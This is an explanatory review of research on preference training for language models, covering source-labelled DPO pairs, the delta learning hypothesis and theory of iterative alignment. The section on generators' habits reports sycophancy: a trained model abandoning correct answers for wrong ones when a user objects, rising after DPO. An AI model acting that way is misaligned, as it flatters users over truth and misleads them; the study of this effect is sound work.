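Source-based labels are often wrong, yet models trained on them often improve. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that preference training depends mainly on the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses (the delta), and much less on how good either response is. Both can be worse than what the model being trained would write, as long as the chosen one is usually better than the rejected one. The model learns from the difference what makes a response better, and can improve beyond the quality of the chosen response.

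### Two small models in place of a judge

For their main test, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the preference data of Tülu 3. In the original recipe, large models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers. The scoring alone costs about $10,000. In the rebuilt version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one, and no one compared the responses in each pair. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

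The researchers then used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 that has been through SFT but not preference training. The table shows six of the eleven benchmarks and the average over all eleven. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 3B | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | After source-labelled pairs | After original Tülu 3 pairs |
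|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| IFEval | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| AlpacaEval-2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| Average of eleven | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

Pairs labelled by model improved training as much as pairs labelled by response. Not every gain shows that Tülu learned from weak data, because Qwen 2.5 3B was twice as accurate as Tülu on MATH. IFEval is better evidence, since Tülu gained 7 points there from the responses of a model that scored 7 points lower than it did. Pairs from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 0.5B also raised Tülu's average, to 59.3, although the 1.5B model averaged 45.8.

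GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs. At that rate, it would have reversed roughly 53,000 of the 271,000 labels. But when Geng and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses, the average score was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from training on the size-based labels.

### Reversing the labels

A model might improve after DPO for reasons unrelated to the labels, so Geng and colleagues ran two experiments with reversed pairs as a control. The first used an easily counted trait, the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per response.

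| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings, the number in its training examples. DPO trained it to treat more headings as better, and it went on to turn almost every word into a heading because the pairs didn't show how many were enough.

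The second experiment is closer to iterative alignment because the model being trained wrote the chosen responses. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50,000 prompts, and Llama 3.2 3B supplied the rejected answers. DPO raised the 8B model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The differences are small, but the order of the labels clearly mattered.

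In *Decomposing the Delta*, a later study of reasoning models, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model from Nvidia's Nemotron family on mathematics problems. Pairs from a 7B and a 3B model, with no check on the answers, worked about as well as pairs in which DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, wrote both solutions and a verifier picked the correct one. This supports the hypothesis, but the researchers also built pairs from the solutions of a single 4B model. Every combination of right and wrong answers, even a wrong answer chosen over a right one, raised mathematics accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%.

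Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not in the final answer. They may be right, but training on pairs of correct solutions from the same model also helped, and those pairs should have no consistent difference in reasoning quality. Part of the gain may have come from DPO itself, regardless of how the pairs were labelled.

### How wrong labels average out

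Suppose the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses varies from pair to pair along a bell curve, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. The gap is negative in about 42% of pairs, so those labels are wrong. But the average gap over $n$ pairs has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which puts the average two standard errors above zero with 100 pairs and 20 with 10,000. With enough pairs, the chosen responses are clearly better on average, even though we still can't tell which labels are wrong.

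Labelling by model helps on every kind of prompt only if the average gap has the same sign on all of them. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 prompts are about law and have an average gap of −0.4, while the other 8,000 have an average gap of +0.35. The overall average is still 0.2, and 42% of the labels are still wrong. But on the law prompts the average gap is about 18 standard errors below zero, so the labelled pairs there give strong evidence for the wrong preference.

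A 3B model is probably better than a 1.5B model from the same family at nearly everything, so size is a good basis for labelling pairs. Version number is a worse basis, as Qwen3's losses on law questions show.

### The proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, which classifies points by the side of a plane they lie on. Each model is a vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct vector $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of that angle, so that $\alpha = 1$ for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than chance. Two teachers label the same points. Training pushes the student $\theta_0$ towards the labels of the stronger teacher, $\theta_c$, and away from those of the weaker teacher, $\theta_r$.

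Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. If all the vectors have length 1, the average update points along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, and the student starts to improve if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, e_0 \cdot (e_c - e_r)$$

where $e$ is the part of each vector that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, in other words its error. The left side is the useful signal from the gap between the teachers. The right side is large only if the stronger teacher shares the student's errors more than the weaker teacher does. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

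The improvement can be tiny, though. If the errors in that example are exactly perpendicular, the student can reach at most 80.2% accuracy, and training for too long lowers that towards 57%. The theorem explains why the direction tends to be right, but not why Tülu gained six points.

The theorem's claim about most teacher pairs also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. In iterative alignment, the student often writes the chosen responses itself. Setting $\theta_c = \theta_0$ turns the condition into

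$$\alpha_0\, e_0 \cdot e_r > \alpha_r (1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

Training on these pairs fails if the older model is better than chance and its errors are unrelated to the student's. The student already fits its own labels, so training mainly pushes it away from the older model's labels, most of which are correct. Training helps if the older model makes the same errors as the student, only larger. Successive models share many mistakes, which may be why Llama 3.1 8B could learn from pairs that ranked its own answers above those of a smaller model in the same family.

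### Olmo 3's preference data

The Allen Institute for AI labelled pairs by model when training its Olmo 3 models. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, using 200,000 prompts. *Olmo 3* explains that a judge needs responses from a varied pool of models, and few open models make their reasoning available. The team filtered only the chosen responses, since flaws in a rejected response may make the contrast more useful. They report that this stage improved the model's reasoning beyond what SFT alone had achieved and prepared it for reinforcement learning.

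The Olmo 3 team had more choice for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without a reasoning stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that its preference data consisted of 125,000 pairs from the same two Qwen3 models, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The team found that the pairs labelled by model and the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 brought complementary gains, which suggests that the model learned something from each set that it did not learn from the other.

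They also found that it was important to stop training early. If wrong labels were purely random noise, more pairs should help average them out. DPO can overtrain on clean data too, but we would also expect early stopping to help if the pairs contained consistent differences that the model should not learn.

### Averaging also strengthens the generators' habits

Sycophancy is one such difference. Researchers tested it by objecting to models' correct answers to factual questions, for example by saying that an expert disagreed, and counting how often each model switched to a wrong answer. The 7B version of Olmo 3 switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Training on the source-labelled pairs alone gave 35%, while training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full increase. Reversing the source-based labels lowered the rate to 0.6%.

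Qwen3 32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, but its sycophancy was not visible in the data, where the chosen responses agreed with the user's stance about as rarely as the rejected ones (5.9% and 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce the trained model's sycophancy. Across 15 pairs of generators, the ratio of their sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate well. This fits the earlier result that training on source-based labels teaches the reward $\log(A/B)$, which covers everything the two sources do differently.

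Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a superficial feature can predict the labels. Suppose the chosen model uses some feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. A rule that picks the response with the feature, and guesses when both or neither have it, matches the label with probability

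$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the shares are 80% and 20%, the rule is right 80% of the time while ignoring quality. The formula does not include dataset size, so collecting more pairs does not weaken the shortcut. It also does not help if the difference reverses between subjects and cancels overall, because the policy can learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

The shortcuts in real data can be very strong. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to GSM8K problems using only their formatting. They tested two other pairs of models, one of them picked as an extreme case, and the AUROC was 0.83 for one pair and 1.00 for the other.

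Source-labelled pairs also trained worse models in their experiments. They started from the data the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2 1B, which has responses from many models and labels from a judge. Training on this data raised the model's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on the same prompts, but with all the responses from a single pair of models, lowered the average by 0.1 points. Using nine generators, still without a judge, helped three of the four models tested, but the gains were well short of those from the judged data.

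This result conflicts with that of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs matched the results of judged data for both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller models and used different generators, including the pair that generated Olmo 3's data. It is unclear which difference matters. They also did not test whether removing the formatting differences improved training, so the evidence that shortcuts caused the poor results is indirect.

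### When the quality of the responses matters

Besides the delta, it also matters how good the winners are compared with the model being trained. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, imagine a dataset in which the winners score 8 out of 10 and the losers 6. A model that already scores 9 may get worse if training makes the winners more likely. They found this to be a realistic concern, because about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to train.

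Plain DPO leaves open whether each response becomes more or less likely. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) lets the developer decide. The variant APO-zero uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

which raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. It suits data that is better than the model. APO-down suits data that is worse. It makes both responses less likely but lowers the rejected one further. On each dataset that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried, an APO variant gave the best result.

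They also had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to the model's own responses and always marked the revised version as chosen. This label is also based on the source, but the two texts share most of their wording, so the model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn. These pairs worked better than pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch.

Plain DPO can improve a model even when the winners are weak. Geng and colleagues removed the responses of stronger models from UltraFeedback, so that every winner came from a model weaker than the Llama 3 models they were training. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score from 63.9 to 64.5, while SFT on the winners lowered it to 56.1.

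Training can do harm in the opposite case, when both responses are much better than the model's own. Of 21 pairings of Qwen 2.5 models, only 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B made Tülu worse. Both responses in these pairs became less likely during training, so Tülu may have been unlearning good behaviour. APO-zero should help here because it raises the chosen response's probability, but it does not solve the problem of unwanted habits. In the sycophancy study, both APO variants passed on at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

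### Scoring each response with two models

Dr. SoW, short for "density ratio of strong over weak", lies between labelling by source and having a judge compare responses. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, score every response by how much more probable it is under a strong model than under a weak one:

$$r(y) = \log S(y) - \log W(y)$$

$S(y)$ and $W(y)$ are the probabilities that the strong and the weak model give the response. Suppose one response has a log-probability of −40 under the strong model and −45 under the weak one, for a score of 5, and another has −38 and −41, for a score of 3. The first becomes the chosen response. Training on source-based labels teaches the same $\log(A/B)$, but here the developer uses it to score the actual texts, so a response from the weaker model can win. The score still rewards any habit that is more common in the strong model. To make it fit different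 kinds of prompt, the researchers sorted prompts into areas such as safety and mathematics and gave both models instructions for each prompt's area. With labels from Dr. SoW, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval-2 rose by 17.8 points to 40.7%.

Dr. SoW also provides some evidence about iterative alignment, unlike most of the other work. Geng and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Curci and colleagues and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested a single round of preference training, and the Olmo 3 team used one DPO stage. Their generators were separate models, often very different in quality. In iterative alignment, the two sources may be successive versions of the same model that are almost equally good.

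Xu and colleagues tested 221 pairs of models on RewardBench and found that the score's accuracy depended strongly on the gap between the two models. When the gap was close to zero, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. They also found that comparing each checkpoint from iterative DPO with the one just before it gave a much worse signal than comparing it with the original base model. They used these checkpoints only to score existing pairs, so they did not test what happens when a model trains on such labels round after round. Still, the result suggests that a developer who labels by source should take the rejected responses from a much earlier model, not from the previous generation.

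## Does theory say that repeated rounds correct errors or compound them?

Nearly all the results so far come from a single update. Over several updates, later models can correct errors that earlier ones introduced, but they can also add new ones.

### Flips over several updates

Suppose each update fixes 30% of the prompts that the model gets wrong and breaks 10% of those it gets right. If $a_t$ is the accuracy after $t$ updates, then

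$$a_{t+1} = 0.9\,a_t + 0.3\,(1-a_t) = 0.3 + 0.6\,a_t$$

Starting from 60%, accuracy rises to 66%, 69.6% and 71.8% over three updates. By the same formula, accuracy on the prompts that the first model got right falls from 100% to 90%, 84% and 80.4%. So although overall accuracy improves, the final model gets about 20% of those prompts wrong. Without any repairs, it would get 27% of them wrong.

Accuracy levels off at 75%, where each round introduces as many errors as it corrects. By then, the latest model correctly answers 75% of the questions the first model got right and 75% of those it got wrong.

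The calculation assumes that flips are independent. Every prompt the model gets right has the same 10% chance of breaking, whatever its subject and history, and every prompt it gets wrong has the same 30% chance of being fixed. Real flips cluster, as Qwen3's losses in law show, and clustering can change the outcome completely. Here are two other patterns for 1,000 prompts, both with exactly the same first update:

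- *Recurring flips.* 360 prompts are unstable, and the first model gets half of them right. After every update, the model has a two-thirds chance of getting each one right. The other 640 never change.
- *One-way flips.* Broken prompts stay broken and fixed prompts stay fixed. Each update breaks 10% of the remaining original successes and fixes 30% of the remaining original failures.

| Pattern | Accuracy after 1 update | After 3 | After 10 | Original successes now wrong, after 3 | After 10 |
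|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent flips | 66% | 72% | 75% | 20% | 25% |
| Recurring flips | 66% | 66% | 66% | 10% | 10% |
| One-way flips | 66% | 70% | 60% | 27% | 65% |

With one-way flips, accuracy peaks at the third update and returns to its starting level by the tenth. Nobody could predict this from the first update alone. Telling the patterns apart requires results for the same prompts over at least three generations, but the flip rates that Sheng and Lu measured each cover a single update. Their figures for Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro imply that the update made 29% of correct answers wrong and corrected 24% of wrong ones. If later updates had the same rates and flips were independent, accuracy would level off at about 45%, less than two points above Qwen3's score. A better training method could change both rates.

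### When each model shapes the next one's data

Flip accounting takes the rates as given. In iterative alignment they depend on the earlier models, which supply the responses and often the reference model too. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, worked out what this feedback does over many rounds. (This is a different team from the one behind SPIN.)

They mainly studied identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that maximises the win rate directly and doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. Their theory covers one prompt with a fixed list of possible responses, and it assumes that training solves each round exactly. The new policy is then

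$$\pi_{\text{new}}(i) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,\exp\big(\beta\,(P\mu)_i\big), \qquad (P\mu)_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$, and $\mu_j$ is the probability of sampling response $j$ for the comparisons. So $(P\mu)_i$ is response $i$'s win rate against the sampled responses. Training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate.

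The $\beta$ in this formula is the inverse of DPO's. Chen and colleagues maximise the win rate minus $\mathrm{KL}/\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a bigger step. Their $\beta = 5$ corresponds to 0.2 in DPO's notation.

Two further numbers describe how much each round depends on the current model $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\,\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\alpha}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

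With $\alpha = 0$ the reference model stays fixed, and with $\alpha = 1$ each new model becomes the next reference. A fraction $\lambda$ of the samples comes from the current model, and the rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$. Standard iterative DPO corresponds to $\alpha = \lambda = 1$.

### From a 60% preference to 99.3%

Suppose there are two responses, and the judge prefers response 1 to response 2 60% of the time. Response 1's win rate is 0.1 higher than response 2's, whichever model supplies the samples. With $\beta = 5$, one round multiplies the odds of response 1 by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

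If the reference is fixed and gives both responses equal probability, every round starts from even odds, so response 1 reaches 62% in the first round and stays there. If the reference is refreshed, the factors multiply. After ten rounds the odds are $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, and response 1 has a probability of 99.3%. Partial refreshing falls in between: response 1 settles at 73% when $\alpha = 0.5$ and at 92% when $\alpha = 0.8$. When $\alpha = 0.9$, it settles at 99.3%, whereas with full refreshing it continues to rise past that level after the tenth round.

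The judge's preference was only 60% throughout. If it reflects a real split among users, 40% of them now almost never get the response they prefer.

The theory also doesn't define a correct answer. $P$ contains the judge's preferences, and the update follows them whether they are right or wrong. Suppose every prompt has one right and one wrong answer, and the model starts by giving each half the time. On 80% of prompts the judge favours the right answer 60% of the time, and on the other 20% it favours the wrong one 60% of the time. After ten refreshed rounds, overall accuracy rises from 50% to about 80%, but accuracy on the prompts where the judge favours the wrong answer falls from 50% to 0.7%. With a fixed reference, overall accuracy reaches only 57%, but accuracy on those prompts is still 38%.

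So the same ten rounds correct errors on most prompts and compound them on the rest. The model starts out inconsistent on every prompt and becomes reliably right on the first group and reliably wrong on the second.

### A correction that takes 22 rounds

A later round can sometimes undo an earlier round's mistake, even with the same judge, because the judge is comparing different responses. Suppose the judge prefers A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A narrowly beats both of the others. But if all three are equally common in the samples, the first round favours B, because its large margin over C gives it the highest average win rate (63%, against 51% for A).

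Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution avoids this problem for every set of preferences. But for any particular set in which one response beats all the others, some sampling distribution ranks that response first. The distribution in their proof gives more weight to preferred responses, which is roughly what a well-trained model would do on its own.

Applying their update to A, B and C with $\beta = 5$ shows how this works over several rounds:

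- If the reference and the samples are both refreshed, A falls from 33% to 28% in two rounds while B climbs towards 70%. But C is disappearing, and B's advantage disappears with it. From the fourth round A gains on B, and it overtakes B in round 22.
- If the reference is refreshed but the samples always come from the original uniform mixture, C never disappears from the comparisons. B keeps gaining and takes over completely.
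- If the samples are refreshed but the reference stays fixed, the policy settles at 38% A, 48% B and 14% C. The penalty keeps C alive, and B stays ahead.

On-policy data makes the correction possible. A fixed reference limited the damage from a bad judge in the previous example, but here it prevents the correction. The correction is also far too slow to matter in practice. Yuan and colleagues stopped after two rounds of preference training and Pang and colleagues after four, and B would still have been well ahead at either point.

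### Policies that go round in circles

The judge may also have circular preferences. Chen and colleagues analyse three responses where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + a$. A policy that gives each response a third of the probability is a fixed point of the update. But it is unstable, and any policy that starts close to it will circle without settling, if

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

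A fully refreshed reference ($\alpha = 1$) meets this condition whenever any samples are on-policy. For a 60% preference ($a = 0.1$), $\beta = 5$ and fully on-policy data, the policy circles when $\alpha$ is above about 0.96. With a fixed reference, it circles only if $\beta$ exceeds 17.

In the fully refreshed case with $a = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, a full circle through the three responses takes about 22 rounds near the fixed point, and the swings grow by about 4% per round. A developer who stopped after four rounds would see less than a fifth of a circle, which would look like steady progress towards one response. Win rates would not help the developer notice the problem, because each generation beats its predecessor throughout the circle.

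Chen and colleagues also give a condition that rules out circling for any preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\beta\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\big\|_2 < 1$$

The last factor is the largest singular value of the matrix obtained by subtracting one half from every entry of $P$, and it measures how far the judge's preferences are from indifference. If the condition holds, the policy converges to the same point from any starting model. In the three-response example, it holds when $\alpha$ is below 0.57. Between 0.57 and 0.96, a policy that starts near the fixed point returns to it, but one that starts far away is not guaranteed to reach it.

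Convergence is not evidence of quality. The policy with 38% A and 48% B is stable too.

### Collapse onto one response

Repeated rounds have a different effect when preferences aren't circular, and most aren't. Chen and colleagues call preferences *strongly transitive* if the responses can be ranked so that the judge's preference never gets weaker as two responses get further apart in the ranking. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this.

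If the reference is fully refreshed and each response in the order is strictly stronger than the next, the top response's probability tends to 1. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are, tends to 0. With $\alpha$ below 1, some variety remains, but the top response eventually has a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(\exp\Big(\frac{\beta\lambda\delta}{2(1-\alpha)}\Big) - 1\right)^{-1}$$

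where $\delta$ is the smallest difference in win rate between neighbours in the order, measured against the fixed source $\pi_0$ and multiplied by $1-\lambda$. This bound can be very loose. In the two-response example with $\alpha = 0.9$ and half the samples on-policy, it comes out below zero, although the true probability is 99.3%.

Collapse can improve individual responses if the top response really is the best, because the model then gives it every time. But collapse also reduces variety, which matters for creative requests and for finding preference pairs in later rounds. The more serious problem is that the model collapses onto whichever response the judge ranks first, even if its lead is tiny or mistaken.

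Chen and colleagues write that a more diverse reference model cannot fundamentally prevent this concentration, because its influence fades over the rounds. That is true when $\alpha = 1$, but when $\alpha$ is below 1, the fixed part of the reference enters every round, so its influence never fades. If the fixed part gave response 1 in the two-response example a probability of 10%, response 1 would settle at 23% with $\alpha = 0.5$, rather than at 73%.

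### DPO takes bigger steps

Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to DPO. There is no simple formula in this case, because DPO replaces the win rates with the Bradley–Terry rewards that best fit the comparisons. The results are similar, but DPO is less stable. The condition for circling becomes

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16\,a^2\beta^2\lambda^2}{3} \ge 1$$

so DPO starts to circle at a quarter of the step size. With $a = 0.1$ and $\beta = 5$, it circles even when the reference is fixed.

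This is because a 60% preference corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$, about four times the 0.1 by which the win rate exceeds one half. The assumption of exact training is also unrealistic. With SPIN's usual DPO setting of 0.1, which is a $\beta$ of 10 in this notation, solving a single round exactly would turn a 60% preference into a 98% probability. Real training runs stop much earlier, so one round in the theory may correspond to many in practice.

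The condition that guarantees DPO's stability is too strict to be useful. With just four responses and half the samples drawn uniformly, it requires $\beta$ to be below 0.008, even with a fixed reference. The condition is only sufficient, so DPO may well be stable at larger values of $\beta$.

Chen and colleagues simulated the updates to see how common these effects are. They built the preferences from HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset in which people scored responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive sets of preferences and 118 circular ones. They left out the rest.

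Over 3,000 rounds, larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta\lambda$ led to stronger oscillation in the circular sets and less variety in the transitive ones, as the theory predicts. The effect of on-policy data was less clear. According to the paper's discussion, more on-policy data increases concentration, but when the researchers varied $\lambda$ separately from $\beta$, it left the final policies slightly more varied for both IPO and DPO. For DPO, refreshing the reference made little difference to the strength of the oscillations.

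The simulations used no language model, and the circular preferences came from switching between qualities at random, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often real judges have circular preferences. When Chen and colleagues estimated each preference from only five comparisons, runs with large step sizes differed greatly even though the underlying preferences were identical.

### A proof that a poor start stops mattering

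*Why Self-Rewarding Works* seems to reach a much more optimistic conclusion. It studies the loop in which a response's reward is the log-probability that the current model gives it. The paper measures how undecided a model is by

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the model's most probable response to prompt $x$. A model that gives its favourite response half the time on every prompt has $\kappa = 2$, and one that gives it 1% of the time has $\kappa = 100$.

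A single round can fail if the starting model does not strongly favour one response. In the hardest cases, whatever the algorithm, the new model gives its most likely response a probability of one half or less on a share of prompts that is at least of the order of $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$, where $\kappa_0$ describes the starting model and $n$ is the number of training pairs. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely response on these prompts. Suppose that response starts with one word and has a probability of 40%, while two other responses both start with a different word and have 30% each. Greedy decoding picks the second word, which has a total probability of 60%, and can no longer produce the most likely response.

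For $T$ rounds, the main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the series gives its favourite response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The second term in the brackets depends on the starting model and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The first doesn't shrink, which leaves an error floor that only more data per round can lower. With 10,000 pairs per round and $c = 0.01$, each extra round divides the second term by about 3.3.

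The theorem is weaker than it looks, because $c$ covers every model in the series, including the first. If the first model is undecided, $c$ is small. The two definitions also imply that $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ never exceeds $1/\sqrt{c}$, so the term that shrinks with more rounds is never larger than the constant term. However many rounds the developer runs, the bound can fall by at most half, and its floor still depends on how undecided the starting model was on its worst prompt.

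The paper also points out that models in self-rewarding experiments tend to improve quickly and then plateau, as exponential decay would predict. This is only weak support, because Pang and colleagues' gains levelled off in the same way when a program checked the answers.

### One paper's success is the other's collapse

The two analyses are compatible because they describe the same outcome, in which the model gives almost all its probability to one response. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* treats this outcome as success, while Chen and colleagues call it collapse.

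| | Chen and colleagues | *Why Self-Rewarding Works* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | A fixed judge | The current model's own probabilities |
| Circular preferences | Possible | Impossible, since probabilities form a single scale |
| Reference model | Fixed, refreshed or a mixture | Always the previous model |
| Training data | Unlimited | $n$ pairs per round |
| Conditions needed in every round | None beyond exact training | A minimum confidence and a clear favourite; the model class must contain the ideal policy |
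| Favourite response near 100% | Collapse | Success |

Neither analysis considers whether the favourite response is correct. If the log-probability is the reward and each round is solved exactly, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1 + 1/\beta}$$

with $\beta$ now in DPO's usual sense. Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so the first favourite remains the favourite. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer's probability rises to 60%, 69%, 83% and 96% over four rounds. If the right answer had started at 55%, it would have risen in the same way.

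Repeated rounds therefore make the first model more consistent but don't correct its mistakes. A model can gain a lot from this. If its most likely answer is usually right but it often gives others, training makes that answer the only one, and accuracy approaches the share of prompts on which it was right at the start. On the other prompts, the model stops giving the right answers it occasionally gave before. The theorem assumes a much smaller $\beta$, on the order of 0.01 for 10,000 pairs, at which exact training would do nearly all of this in one round.

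This result doesn't carry over directly to Yuan and colleagues' experiment. Their model graded responses against a rubric, and a model can give a response a low probability but still correctly grade it as good. Grading can therefore rank responses differently than their probabilities would, which can correct errors but can also introduce the model's biases as a grader.

### How much do later rounds add?

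Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, found conditions under which two rounds do most of the work. They start with a number $U(x,y)$ for how strongly people prefer response $y$ to response $x$. Their method repeatedly replaces the current response $x$ with a new one, chosen with probability proportional to

$$\mu_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{U(x,y)}$$

where $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model that never changes. They compare this with Nash learning from human feedback, which treats alignment as a game between two policies. One simple way of computing its solution is the same as Chen and colleagues' IPO loop with a fixed reference and fully on-policy data.

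The number of useful rounds depends on how well a single score per response can explain the preferences. If it can do so perfectly, $U(x,y)$ is just the difference between two scores, and both methods finish in one round. This is why response 1 reached 62% at once in the earlier example and stayed there. Otherwise, Koriyama and Liang measure the part that scores can't explain by the largest error that remains after fitting them as well as possible. Call this $u$. Each further round of the Markov chain multiplies the distance to its final distribution by at most

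$$\min\big(1 - e^{-2u},\ u\big)$$

With $u = 0.1$, each round removes at least 90% of the remaining distance. With $u = 2$, each round is guaranteed to remove only 1.8%, so halving the distance could take 38 rounds.

When $u$ is small, the first round of either method gives nearly the same result as ordinary training on a reward equal to a response's average advantage over the reference model's responses. The second round adds the main correction for what that reward leaves out, and the effects of later rounds are negligible by comparison. In a simulation with 20 possible responses, this approximation closely matched the final distributions of both methods.

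Koriyama and Liang suggest that developers could often stop after two rounds when further training is expensive, but this holds only if the reference is fixed. If it is refreshed, every round adds as much as the one before, even when a single score explains the preferences perfectly. Preferences can also fail the test without being circular. The A, B and C example has a clear order, but $u$ is at least 0.67 because A's narrow wins don't fit with B's large win over C.

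The method can also help users who receive a poor response. Suppose three users' preferences form a perfect cycle, so that the best fixed policy gives each of three responses equally often. A user who wants one particular response then needs three attempts on average. If each new attempt is instead the response that most users prefer to the last one, the average falls to two, because the model takes into account which response the user has just rejected.

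### Models that train on one another's outputs

Developers also train on responses from other developers' models, as the Olmo 3 team did with Qwen3. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that keep learning from each other. In each round, both models train on a mixture of real data, unfiltered model outputs and outputs that people have selected, and some of the outputs come from the other model. They learn by imitation, not from preference pairs.

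Earlier work found that more human selection always helps a single model that learns only from its own outputs. Zhang and colleagues show that this can fail with two models, because a change in one affects the other, which then affects the first. They prove that the pair converges if every round includes enough real data. Above that threshold, the final reward differs from that of training on real data alone by an amount at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. The proof requires a loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have.

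They illustrate the backfire with a caption model and an image model, each described by two traits. The caption model's reward depends only on the first trait, and the selected captions raise that trait and lower the second. On its own, this selection should raise the reward, but at the point where the two models balance, selecting more captions lowers it. The example is flawed, though, because its feedback is so strong that training would move away from that balance point.

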